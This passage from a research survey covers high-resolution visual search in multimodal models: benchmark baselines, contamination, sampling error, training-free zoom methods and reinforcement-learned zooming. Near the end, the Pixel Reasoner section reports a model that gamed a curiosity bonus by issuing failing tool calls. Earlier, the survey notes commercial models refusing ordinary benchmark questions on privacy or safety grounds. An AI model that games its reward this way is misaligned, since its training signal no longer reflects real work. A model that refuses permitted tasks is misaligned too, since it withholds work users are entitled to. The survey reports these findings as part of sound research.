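Human scores fell by 4.8 points overall on the smaller version. People can zoom in on an 8K image, so they had less to gain from the crop than a model whose input gets shrunk. The crop may have made some questions harder by removing the surroundings, but with only 200 questions, ordinary variation in people's mistakes could also explain the drop.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Once Is Enough*, tested the role of the surroundings more directly by masking more and more of the background in high-resolution images until only the target's box was left. Accuracy rose when they masked a moderate amount of the background and fell when they masked most of it. Masking adds no detail to the target, so the surroundings matter in their own right. They conclude that the background contains distractions but also reference points that a model needs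 to judge positions and make comparisons.

A cleaner test of resolution would, without cropping, shrink each 8K image to several sizes, much as Ge and colleagues did with V* Bench. This would change the number of pixels while keeping the surroundings the same.

### What a guess is worth

Random guessing scores 36.0% on V* Bench because many questions have only two options. The published chance level for attribute questions is 26.7%, which implies that eight of them also have two options rather than four. A model that answered every attribute question correctly and guessed on every spatial one would average 80.1%, so a model could score around 80% without being able to compare positions at all.

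Guessing inflates the spatial score in particular. If a model can solve a share k of the two-option questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 85% corresponds to solving only 70% of the questions.

HR-Bench addresses a different problem: models often favour an option because of its position in the list. Wang and colleagues asked each question four times, moving the options along by one place each time, and averaged the results. A model that always chose the first option would be right once in the four attempts at each question, and so would score 25%.

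In MME-RealWorld, the fifth option, E, is the right answer to at most 5% of the questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the models they examined chose it much more often. Larger models tended to choose E when uncertain, while smaller ones tended to choose A.

Choosing E is sensible when a model can't find the object, but it lowers the model's score. On questions the model cannot answer, picking at random among A to D would be right about 24% of the time, while picking E would be right at most 5%. A zooming method that only made the model guess among A to D instead of choosing E could therefore gain up to 19 points on those questions, even if its crops never contained the target. Researchers could check for this by reporting how often the model chooses E with and without zooming.

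This probably explains some strange results from 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 6.7% on satellite images and 2.6% on counting objects in them, far below the 20% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues report that commercial models often chose E and sometimes refused to answer for privacy or safety reasons. The companies also limited uploads to 5 megabytes for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 megabytes for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the team had to compress the largest images. The commercial models' scores in that paper therefore partly reflect cautious answering and upload limits as well as visual ability.

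### Answers without the image

Wu and Xie did not test how many V* Bench questions a model can answer without the images, which is a common check on a benchmark. However, several models from 2023 did no better than chance even with a coarse view of the image (LLaVA scored 35.6% and InstructBLIP 34.0%), which suggests that the wording of the questions gave them little help. A stronger language model might guess better, for instance by knowing what stools are usually made of.

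Wang and colleagues tested eight open models on HR-Bench 8K with and without the images. They report how many points each model gained from having the images, so a model's score without them is its normal score minus that gain.

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 1.5, 26 billion parameters | 57.9% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| LLaVA-HR-X, 13 billion | 46.9% | 29.6% |
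| LLaVA-HR-X, 7 billion | 41.6% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 40.8% | 34.9% |
| Yi-VL, 34 billion | 39.0% | 35.6% |
| Yi-VL, 6 billion | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 37.8% | 32.8% |

The models averaged 33.5% on HR-Bench without images, well above the 25% expected from chance. The wording of the questions and general knowledge evidently help, so 25% is too low a baseline. Yi-VL with 34 billion parameters scored just 3.4 points higher with the images than without them.

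The main MME-RealWorld results do not include a test without images. But LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 24.9%, about what guessing among the first four options would give, so the wording of the questions can't have helped that model much.

### Labels and training data

The human scores roughly indicate how reliable the answer keys are. On V* Bench, people scored 98.95%, agreeing with the key on 189 of the 191 questions, and both disagreements were about attributes. Wu and Xie do not say who took the test, but serious labelling problems would probably have lowered this score.

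HR-Bench is harder to judge. People missed about a fifth of its cross-object questions in the 8K version and a quarter in the 4K version. Some of those errors may come from difficult geography or arithmetic, and others from wrong or ambiguous answers that survived the experts' check of GPT-4o's work. The two kinds of error can't be separated using the overall score, so it is unclear how high a perfect model would score. Zhang and colleagues avoided model-written questions for MME-RealWorld because models can introduce errors, and had at least two researchers check each annotation.

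The benchmarks may also suffer from contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on test material. All three use images that were already public. The sources for MME-RealWorld include nuScenes, a driving dataset, and VisDrone, a collection of drone footage, and developers use both to train other systems. Annotators wrote the driving questions from labels in the source datasets, so a model trained on those datasets could have learned facts about a test image without being trained on the test question.

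SEAL has less of this problem on V* Bench, because Wu and Xie's list of its training datasets does not include SA-1B. The risk is greater for later models, since the questions themselves have been public for years. Helm and Gurevych (2026) warn in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* that many real-world benchmarks are contaminated, and give this as a reason for using artificial images. Their warning is general and is not a finding about these three benchmarks.

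Wang and colleagues checked HR-Bench for contamination by comparing each multimodal model's score without images to the score of the language model it was built on. A model that had seen the questions during its training on images and text should answer more of them correctly without images than the original language model does. The average difference was 3.6 points, or about seven questions, compared with 13.3 points on MMBench, an older and more general test. This suggests little contamination in the models of 2024, but it can't rule out contamination in models trained after HR-Bench became public.

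### Scores in 2024 and 2026

When HR-Bench appeared, InternVL2 had the best score on the 4K version (71.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best on the 8K version (62.8%). On MME-RealWorld, Qwen2-VL scored highest on the perception questions (59.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the reasoning questions (44.1%). SEAL had the best of the original V* Bench results, at 75.4%.

Open models trained to zoom had passed most of these scores by 2026. Helm and Gurevych compare several of them with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

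| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without zooming | 72.3% | 57.8% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| DeepEyes v2 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Helm and Gurevych's best model | 89.0% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 67.1% |

The best model on V* Bench missed 21 questions, while people missed only two. On HR-Bench 4K, the best model is within three points of the human score, but on the 8K version the gap is 13 points. Mao and colleagues report an average of 82.7% across V* Bench and both versions of HR-Bench, slightly above the 80.4% for Helm and Gurevych's best model. Mao's team started from another open model, ZwZ-8B, and helped it use the visual tokens it already had, without cropping. All of these models are fairly small, so the table does not show what the largest commercial models could do in 2026.

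The scores also don't show where a model looked. A model may answer correctly after a crop that missed the target, or wrongly after a perfect crop. Researchers need the target's location to tell these cases apart, and Helm and Gurevych note that V* Bench is almost the only zooming benchmark that provides it. But 40% of V* Bench questions involve two objects, which makes a single crop harder to judge.

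### Sampling error

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 85% on the 191 questions of V* Bench extends about 5 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/191) ≈ 0.05).

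| Questions | Number | Score assumed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, all | 191 | 85% | ±5.1 points |
| V* Bench, attribute | 115 | 85% | ±6.5 points |
| V* Bench, spatial | 76 | 85% | ±8.0 points |
| HR-Bench, either version | 200 | 75% | ±6.0 points |
| MME-RealWorld, English part | 23,599 | 65% | ±0.6 points |

HR-Bench's 800 prompts are four attempts at each of 200 questions, so they provide less information than 800 separate questions would. A model that can't find the target in one attempt will probably fail in the other three as well. If r is the correlation between attempts at the same question, the effective number of questions is 800/(1 + 3r). This is 800 when r = 0, giving a margin of error of 3.0 points, and 235 when r = 0.8, giving a margin of 5.5 points. Rotating the options removes the effect of their order but adds little new information. Averaging the 8K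 and 4K scores also adds little, because both come from the same 200 questions.

The margin of error for MME-RealWorld is slightly too narrow because many of its images appear in two or more questions. Counting each image only once would widen it to about 0.9 points, which is still very small. A subset of 2,000 questions would have a margin of about two points. Some tasks contain only about 100 questions, so a score of 65% on one of them could be off by nine points.

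Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. When Helm and Gurevych ran Mini-o3 themselves, it scored 86.9% on V* Bench, or 166 correct answers, against 170 for their own best model. If the two models disagreed on 20 questions, with one right on 12 and the other on 8, the gap could easily be chance, since two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about half the time. For chance to be an unlikely explanation, one model would have to win 15 to 5, a lead of about five percentage points on the whole benchmark.

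Differences in how researchers run a test can matter even more. Mao and colleagues report an average of 72.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B across V* Bench and the two versions of HR-Bench before they apply their method. Helm and Gurevych's scores for the same model without zooming average 60.3%. The gap might come from differences in the prompt, the token budget or the way the software extracts the model's answer, but not from the choice of questions, because both teams used the same benchmarks. The 12-point gap is nearly twice the 6.6-point improvement that Mao and colleagues report from their method.

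## Search without retraining the model (2024–2026)

SEAL's search depended on two models that Wu and Xie had trained for it. Using the same search with a newer model would have required repeating the training, and stronger open models were appearing every few months. In 2024, researchers began writing search procedures that use an existing model without changing its weights, which they call training-free methods.

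### Divide, Conquer and Combine

Wang and colleagues, who built HR-Bench, first tested whether text could make up for lost pixels. They wrote detailed descriptions of the 8K images by hand, giving the objects' attributes and relative positions without directly stating the answers. Adding these descriptions to the prompt raised accuracy considerably, about as much as replacing the image with the region that contained the evidence.

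However, the people who wrote the descriptions could see the details, and a text that gives the colour of each object nearly answers a question about one object's colour. The pilot therefore shows that models can use such text, but it does not show whether they can write it. Divide, Conquer and Combine (DC²) is a procedure in which the model writes its own descriptions.

The software cuts the image into quarters and repeats this on each quarter until a part's width or height is at most that of the encoder's input, which is 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5. At each level it averages similar-looking parts into one, so several parts showing clear sky need only one description. This could hide a small target, because a bird in one of four averaged parts would keep only a quarter of its contrast.

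The model then describes the smallest patches, and a second prompt turns each description into a list of objects. For a larger part, the model writes a combined description from the image of that part and the descriptions of the patches inside it.

Because a cut through an object can lead the model to name something that isn't there, the software compares the lists from successive levels. It keeps only objects that appear in both,

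Ô(l) = O(l) ∩ O(l+1),

where O(l) is the list for a part at level l and O(l+1) is the list from the patches inside it. The two lists are not independent, because the model reads the lower-level descriptions before it writes the higher one and may repeat their mistakes. The check still helps: without it, LLaVA-1.5's score on V* Bench dropped from 57.3% to 52.6%.

The software stores the surviving objects with the coordinates of their patches. A text retriever then selects the stored objects that best match the user's question. The model is given the matching patches and writes down anything relevant to the question. It then answers from the whole image with this text added to the prompt, but without the patch images.

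The method doesn't use the question until retrieval, so the model processes irrelevant areas such as pavement as thoroughly as the target. An 8K frame produces 256 smallest patches and 85 larger parts, which at two prompts each requires 682 prompts before any merging. The method also can't retrieve an object that the descriptions don't mention.

On HR-Bench 8K, merging patches raised the speed only from 2.8 to 3.1 questions per minute, and accuracy stayed at 39.5%. Merging more patches raised the speed to 5.0 questions per minute but lowered accuracy to 35.5%. When Wang and colleagues ran DC² at the same speed as V* search, it scored 36.5% and V* search scored 35.6%, a difference of about two questions.

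The four models in the main results gained only 1.1 to 3.4 points on HR-Bench 8K, while three models gained 5 to 12 points on V* Bench. The repeated division mattered most. Without it, LLaVA-1.5 scored 43.9% on V* Bench, below the 46.2% it reached with no help.

### Zoom Eye

In *ZoomEye*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) let the question direct the search from the start and gave the model the crop itself instead of a description. Their method first prompts the model, with a few worked examples, to list the objects it needs. The software then divides the image into quarters, as V* does, but uses the model's yes-or-no answers to decide which part to examine next.

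For each part, one prompt asks whether the object is visible, and another asks whether zooming in further might reveal it. These roughly correspond to feature guidance and scene guidance. The software ignores the wording of the reply and turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a confidence,

c = 2 × (P(yes) − 0.5),

which runs from −1 to 1. The priority of a part is

α × c(might be found) + (1 − α) × c(visible).

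Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that a kettle is visible in one part of a kitchen and a 90% probability that it might be found there. These probabilities correspond to confidences of −0.8 and 0.8, which give a priority of 0.16 when α = 0.6.

Shen and colleagues write that the "might be found" confidence should count most in wide views, where small objects are hard to see. Their printed formula for α does the opposite, with α rising from 0.2 or 0.6 for the whole image to 1 for the smallest parts, so either the formula or the explanation must contain a mistake.

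A third prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question from the current view. The search stops when the model's confidence that it can reaches a threshold, 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for newer models. If the search runs long, the software lowers the threshold by 0.1 every two steps until the best view so far qualifies. The search fails only if the threshold falls below zero, meaning the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for every view.

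For counting questions, the software instead keeps every part that seems to contain the object, down to the second level of division. It then draws one box around all the parts it kept, and newer models receive this crop alongside the whole image.

| Model, without → with Zoom Eye | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K, one object | HR-Bench 8K, across objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 48.7% → 83.3% | 33.0% → 65.5% | 31.3% → 36.0% |
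| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 69.1% → 84.8% | 61.5% → 89.8% | 53.3% → 57.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 75.4% → 90.6% | 67.3% → 88.5% | 52.3% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 77.0% → 89.0% | 80.5% → 84.8% | 45.3% → 52.0% |

The 35-point gain for LLaVA-1.5 is now mainly of historical interest, because that model's input is so small. Models that accept larger images gained 12 to 16 points on V* Bench. Gains on HR-Bench's cross-object questions were much smaller, and one model's score fell.

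For a more direct comparison with SEAL, Shen and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with SEAL's input size of 224 pixels. With Zoom Eye, it scored 81.6% on V* Bench, compared with SEAL's 75.4%, even though SEAL's search model used a larger 768-pixel input. Evidently, this benchmark does not require a specially trained search module. However, Zoom Eye was not entirely general, since Shen and colleagues wrote separate worked examples for V* Bench and HR-Bench.

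LLaVA-OneVision answered 93.5% of questions correctly when the search box covered at least half of the target and 54.6% when it did not. This suggests that locating the target improves accuracy, but the questions where the search failed may also have been harder.

### DyFo

Any search that cuts an image into quarters can split its target. *DyFo* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed grid by pairing the multimodal model with a "visual expert", Lang-Segment-Anything, which outlines objects that match a written phrase. Each search state consists of a region and a phrase. To narrow the focus, the model names what to look for and the expert finds it. The software can also widen the region in case it was too tight.

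Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, chooses which state to develop next. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(f, a) + w × √(ln N(f) / N(c)),

where Q(f, a) is the reward collected so far by taking that action from state f, N(f) is the number of visits to f, and N(c) is the number of visits to the state c that the action leads to. The weight w controls how much the search favours states it has rarely tried. After ten visits to f, the square root is 1.52 for a state visited once and 0.68 for one visited five times, so a neglected region can win despite a lower reward.

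A region whose content agrees with its phrase receives a reward equal to its effective share of the image area. Other regions receive none. When the search reaches its iteration limit, the software weights the model's answer from each region by that region's reward. If effective area means the size of the region, an answer from a region covering 20% of the image counts ten times as much as one from a region covering 2%. This weighting takes the surroundings into account, but it also favours the views in which a small target is hardest to see.

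DyFo raised Qwen2-VL's score on V* Bench from 72.3% to 81.2%. Most of the gain came from spatial questions, which rose from 68.4% to 82.9%. With only the narrowing action or only the widening action, the spatial score stayed at about 70%, so most of the spatial improvement required both.

The advantage over SEAL that Li and colleagues report for DyFo depends on the stronger base model, Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL was already within about three points of SEAL without search, while LLaVA-1.5 with DyFo reached only 59.2%.

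They also report an average search length of 3.20 steps, compared with 4.90 when the software divides images evenly. These averages count only the steps taken to reach the region with the highest reward. A system in use would have to search further to confirm that no other region has a higher reward, so its searches would take longer.

### Retrieval-Augmented Perception

Another weakness of searches that start from the whole image is that they first choose where to look using the view in which the target is least visible. Wenbin Wang, the lead author of DC², worked on this problem with a partly different team. *Retrieval-Augmented Perception* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) borrows a technique that language models use for long documents, in which software retrieves only the relevant passages.

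Retrieval-Augmented Perception (RAP) cuts the image into crops. A retrieval model, VisRAG, converts the question and each crop into vectors, and RAP ranks the crops by how closely their vectors match the question's. RAP then joins the top-ranked crops into a new, smaller image, which replaces the original.

The software keeps the crops in their relative positions. Suppose the image is divided into a four-by-four grid of crops, and the three best lie in the first and third rows and the first and fourth columns. Deleting the rows and columns that contain none of these three crops leaves a two-by-two image with one blank square. Objects on the left stay on the left, but the distances between objects change.

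In a pilot with LLaVA-1.6 on HR-Bench 8K, retrieval with this layout raised accuracy on one-object questions from 37.2% to 59.5% but lowered it on cross-object questions from 44.2% to 30.0%. Arranging the crops by score instead lowered cross-object accuracy to 26.8%, so keeping the layout recovered only about three of the 17 points lost.

The pilot also showed that questions about one object need few crops and cross-object questions need more. RAP therefore builds candidate images that keep different proportions of the crops and explores them in an order modelled on A*. It chooses among them using the similarity scores and the model's confidence that a candidate contains enough information. The team rejected Monte Carlo tree search because its random sampling can give different results for the same image.

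Wang and colleagues report that RAP improved the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by 43% on V* Bench and 19% on HR-Bench. In *Look Before You Zoom*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) independently tested RAP on the 7-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 69.1% on 123 V* Bench questions and from 35.0% to 50.6% on part of HR-Bench 4K, but fell from 74.0% to 71.1% on everyday photographs with large targets.

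### What the searches cost

All four methods have results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The starting scores differ because the teams ran the tests differently, and Tran and colleagues used only part of V* Bench, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What guides it | What ends it | Calls needed | V* Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC² | Nothing while dividing, then the question at retrieval | Patches reach the encoder's input size | 170 prompts for an average V* Bench image, before merging | 46.2% → 57.3% |
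| Zoom Eye | The model's yes-or-no confidence | Confidence that the view is sufficient | Up to 66 yes-or-no checks for an average search | 48.7% → 83.3% |
| DyFo | Agreement between model and visual expert | Limit on iterations | At least two model calls and one expert call per new region | 48.7% → 59.2% |
| RAP | Similarity to the question, then the model's confidence | Confidence that the joined crops are sufficient | One retriever call per crop, one model check per candidate image | 36.6% → 69.1% |

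The figures for DC² and Zoom Eye follow from their published procedures. DC²'s prompts also take longer to run, since most require the model to write a description, while Zoom Eye's require only the probability of one word.

Counting steps can give the wrong impression of cost. Shen and colleagues found that Zoom Eye needed fewer steps on average when it divided each view into more parts: 8.20 steps with four parts, 5.71 with nine and 5.02 with sixteen. But every step except the last requires two checks on each new part, and every view requires one check on whether the model can answer. For s steps and m parts, this makes up to

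s + 2m(s − 1)

checks, or about 66, 90 and 134. The version with the fewest steps therefore makes about twice as many calls, though a system could run many of them at the same time.

Search also wastes effort on questions that don't need it. Zoom Eye limits this by first checking whether the model can answer from the whole image. Tran and colleagues trained a small program, ViRGo, to choose between answering directly, using RAP, and cropping the image once where the model's attention is strongest, as in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. ViRGo bases its choice on the target's estimated size, the model's confidence in its first answer and the image resolution.

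On a mix of small and large targets, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.6% with direct answering and 60.9% with either RAP or the single attention-based crop. ViRGo raised this to 63.2% and took half as long as RAP. RAP does more work than the single crop but clearly outperformed it only on V* Bench, by 14 points.

### VisLens: locating the target in one pass

*VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) removed the repeated questioning. It builds on the logit lens, a technique for examining what a language model represents internally. The last stage of a language model converts vectors into word probabilities, and the logit lens applies this conversion to vectors from earlier stages. Applied to visual tokens, it yields words such as "trousers" or "cone" for particular places in the image.

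Early vectors are not in the form the last stage requires, so He and colleagues trained a small network to translate them. The network learns, without human labels, to reproduce the words that the model's own final layer would give for each visual token. It adds about 0.05% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model. VisLens therefore needs some training, but the multimodal model itself stays unchanged.

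The software extracts object names from the question and marks the visual tokens whose decoded words match them. It groups neighbouring matches into a box for each target, covering at most a fifth of the image, and crops these boxes. The model then answers from the crops and the whole image. The translator decodes the visual tokens before they enter the language model's first layer, so locating the target requires no extra query to the model.

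Separate teams tested VisLens and Zoom Eye on LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters.

| Method, before → after | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Eye | 75.4% → 90.6% | 63.0% → 69.6% | 59.8% → 69.3% |
| VisLens | 73.3% → 81.7% | 63.8% → 69.4% | 58.5% → 68.6% |

On HR-Bench, one pass was almost as accurate as the repeated search. On V* Bench, Zoom Eye's published score is nine points higher, or about 17 questions, and only two of those points come from its higher starting score.

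He and colleagues report that VisLens is 4.8 times faster than Zoom Eye on V* Bench, 12.5 times faster on HR-Bench 4K and 22.2 times faster on HR-Bench 8K. They extrapolated Zoom Eye's results to match VisLens's accuracy, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The measured times are firmer evidence that VisLens is fast. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it took 0.98 seconds per question on V* Bench and 1.47 on HR-Bench 8K, while Thyme, a model trained to zoom, took 8.78 and 12.51 seconds with similar accuracy.

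Much of the accuracy gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V* Bench, from 64.9% to 74.3%, may depend on how He and colleagues ran the baseline. Helm and Gurevych measured 72.3% for the same model without zooming.

Replacing the lens with SAM 3, a model that outlines named objects, produced smaller gains on V* Bench, 1.0 to 6.3 points across three models compared with 8.4 to 10.0 for VisLens. At its default confidence setting, SAM 3 often found no match for small or unclear targets, while VisLens produced a crop for more than 90% of questions. A lower confidence setting for SAM 3 might have narrowed the gap.

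On a separate set of small objects from COCO, VisLens's crops fully contained the target only 39% of the time. Using the model's final layer to place the crops gave almost the same result, so running the whole model first would barely have helped.

VisLens also depends on the image tokens producing the right word. In one failure, the tokens around a broom produced "branches", "leaves" and "shovel", and the software found no match. Charts and written text cause similar trouble, because a single token may cover only a digit or part of a line. Zoom Eye can return to another part of the image when its first choice looks wrong, but VisLens doesn't try again after a failed search, so the model must answer without a crop of the missing object.

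## Models trained to zoom for themselves, from o3 onwards (2025–2026)

In the training-free methods, researchers wrote the search procedure and the model only carried out its steps. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which choose whether, where and how many times to crop an image, an ability known as agentic zooming. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), both models can crop, zoom into and rotate a user's image while they reason, without a separate specialised model.

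OpenAI reported a score of 95.7% on V* Bench, which it described as "largely solving the benchmark". That score corresponds to about eight wrong answers, compared with 47 for SEAL and two for people.

The same post listed three weaknesses. The models sometimes made redundant crops, which led to very long chains of reasoning. They could misread an image even when a crop had helped. They could also reason differently each time they attempted the same question, sometimes reaching a wrong answer.

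OpenAI compared the new models with its earlier ones, so the reported improvement includes the effects of other changes as well as the image tools. It did not explain how it trained the models to use the tools, and *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as undisclosed. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them in its API.

In an outside test, Li, Yao and colleagues (*InSight-o3*, 2025) got a much lower score of 76.4% on V* Bench, running o3 through the API in its default configuration. They note that the API shrinks large images to about 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. It is unclear whether o3 could use its image tools in this test. *LogT* (2026) gave o3 a code tool on another benchmark but took o3's V* Bench score from OpenAI.

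### The zooming loop

Researchers outside OpenAI had to design their own training. Most of the resulting open models, including DeepEyes, start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and use a similar loop.

In DeepEyes, the prompt describes a zoom tool. The model reasons in text, then either answers or requests a crop by writing the coordinates of a box's top-left and bottom-right corners. Software cuts that region out of the original image, encodes it and adds it to the conversation. The model continues with the question, the full image, its earlier reasoning and the new crop all available, and can ask for another crop. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to six crops during training.

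In one example, the model was asked whether a wetsuit was wet. Its first crop was badly placed and gave no useful clues. It then cropped the area around the wetsuit and answered that the suit was wet, based on the dark, clinging fabric and the wet sand.

A model that hasn't been trained to zoom cannot do so reliably just because the prompt offers a tool. When Helm and Gurevych gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a zoom tool without training it to use one, its score on V* Bench fell from 72.3% to 15.7%. That is well below chance, so the model must often have failed to produce a valid answer.

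### How a reward changes the model

Developers can teach a model to zoom through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples. Someone has to write or generate these examples in full, with sensible crops. Tool-use reinforcement learning needs only questions and answers. The model attempts each question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

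DeepEyes uses the reward

R = R(answer) + R(format) + [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0] × R(tool).

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second penalises badly structured output. The third adds a bonus for using at least one crop, but only if the answer is correct.

Most of these models turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

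Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the bonus for zooming is 0.5. This example uses invented values and omits the format term. The advantages depend on how the bonus works.

| Attempt | No bonus | Bonus for any crop | Bonus only with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
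| Correct, with a crop | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Correct, without a crop | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, with a crop | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, without a crop | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.96 |

Without a bonus for zooming, the reward doesn't favour an attempt that zoomed over one that didn't. If any crop earns a bonus, it partly offsets the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model can gain by cropping at random. Giving the bonus only when the answer is also correct avoids this, though a model can still earn it with a useless crop on a question it would have answered correctly anyway.

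Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. Training tries to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) set the limits at 0.8 and 1.3. Once a token in a good attempt has become 1.3 times as likely, the formula gives no further credit for raising it, which prevents one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The calculation leaves out the tokens of the crops themselves, because the model did not write them.

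If all attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly.

### Why models stop zooming

DeepEyes learned to zoom by reinforcement learning alone. Its training set had 47,000 questions: 22,000 from Wu and Xie's training data for visual search, 14,000 about scientific charts and 11,000 reasoning problems. Zheng and colleagues kept search questions only if the model could answer them when given the correct region. Training ran for 80 rounds of updates, each with 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, or about 328,000 attempts in all.

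The model went through three phases in training. For the first 20 rounds, it made more and more crops, but in poor locations. From then until about round 45, it cropped often and with increasing accuracy. After that, it made fewer crops while its accuracy stayed high. Its score rose from 71.2% to 90.1% on V* Bench and from 65.3% to 72.6% on HR-Bench 8K.

Without the tool bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. It still scored 87.4% on V* Bench, about five fewer correct answers than the full version. A version given a bonus for any crop, right or wrong, also scored 87.4%.

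The choice of training questions seems to have mattered more. Trained only on the unfiltered search questions, the model scored 86.9% on V* Bench, a gain of nearly 16 points, but its HR-Bench 4K score rose only from 68.8% to 68.9%. Zheng and colleagues describe this version as offering minimal benefit. The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that much of the V* Bench gain came from practice on questions similar to those in the test. Training on the filtered search questions raised the HR-Bench 4K score to 74.1%.

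*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model stops zooming during training. At first it reasons well in text but crops badly, so attempts with crops earn lower rewards on average. Many training questions also don't need a crop. The model therefore zooms less and never gets enough practice to improve, which Su and colleagues call a learning trap.

They used two remedies. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,500 worked examples, of which 5,500 involved operations on images, web pages or videos. GPT-4o described the full image and then the correct region, and software joined these descriptions with the crop in between. They did this rather than copy GPT-4o's reasoning directly because it had sometimes ignored a bad crop and still answered correctly. In some examples, they inserted a wrong crop before the right one to teach the model to recover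 from mistakes. They excluded the wrong crop from the training signal so that the model wouldn't learn to make it.

The second remedy was a reward for curiosity,

r′ = r + α × max(H − z, 0) × [1 if this attempt zoomed, otherwise 0] − β × max(n − N, 0).

Here r is the reward for a correct answer, z is the share of attempts at this question that zoomed, and n is the number of visual operations in the attempt. H is the target share, N is the number of operations allowed without penalty, and α and β set the weights. Helm and Gurevych give the target share as 30%. If a model uses zoom in two of 16 attempts, each of those two earns a bonus of 0.175α. If it uses zoom in five or more, the share exceeds 30% and there is no bonus.

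Pixel Reasoner scored 84.3% on V* Bench, compared with 70.4% for the original model. After training on worked examples alone, it scored 79.0%. With reinforcement learning but no curiosity bonus, the model stopped zooming, as the share of attempts that used visual operations fell from about 55% to zero. It still scored 81.1%, achieving about three quarters of the full gain.

The curiosity bonus can also produce pointless zooming. A version of the model trained without examples of recovering from mistakes kept making requests that returned errors, then answered from its textual reasoning. It received both the bonus and the reward for the answer without using the crops.

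### Longer searches

Lai and colleagues report that DeepEyes makes about one crop per question on HR-Bench 4K. They built Mini-o3 for questions where a model usually looks in the wrong place first.

Mini-o3 also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lai and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone, but the model gave short answers after few crops. They then wrote six example searches by hand and prompted another model to imitate them on new questions. They kept about 6,000 searches that ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned the model on them. For reinforcement learning, they used 4,000 difficult questions from their own VisualProbe collection and 4,000 from the DeepEyes set.

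The crops from a long search must all fit within the 32,000 tokens the model could process per question, and a 12-megapixel image uses about 15,000. Lai and colleagues cut the limit to 2 megapixels per image, or about 2,600 tokens, so that around a dozen images of that size would fit. This makes the first view coarser, but the model can still crop from the original image.

Lai and colleagues also changed how training treats unfinished searches. They allowed only six turns per attempt rather than 16, which cut a training run from ten days to about three. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by a crop or an answer. At the start of training, more than 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens. GRPO would normally give these a reward of zero, teaching the model to answer early even when it hadn't found the target. They instead left unfinished attempts out of the update, a technique they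 call over-turn masking.

Mini-o3 could then search for more turns after training than it had during training. On the hardest VisualProbe questions, its accuracy kept rising as the turn limit increased from four to 32. About 14% of its correct answers on these questions took at least eight turns, compared with 1% for a version trained without masking. Mini-o3 scored 48.0% on them, compared with 35.1% for DeepEyes and 23.9% for the original Qwen model.

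Mini-o3's advantage was smaller on the older benchmarks. It scored 88.2% on V* Bench, averaged over 32 attempts per question, against 75.5% for the original model. When the team ran the other open models in the same way, Pixel Reasoner scored 86.3%, two points above its published figure, and DeepEyes scored 83.3%, almost seven points below its published figure.

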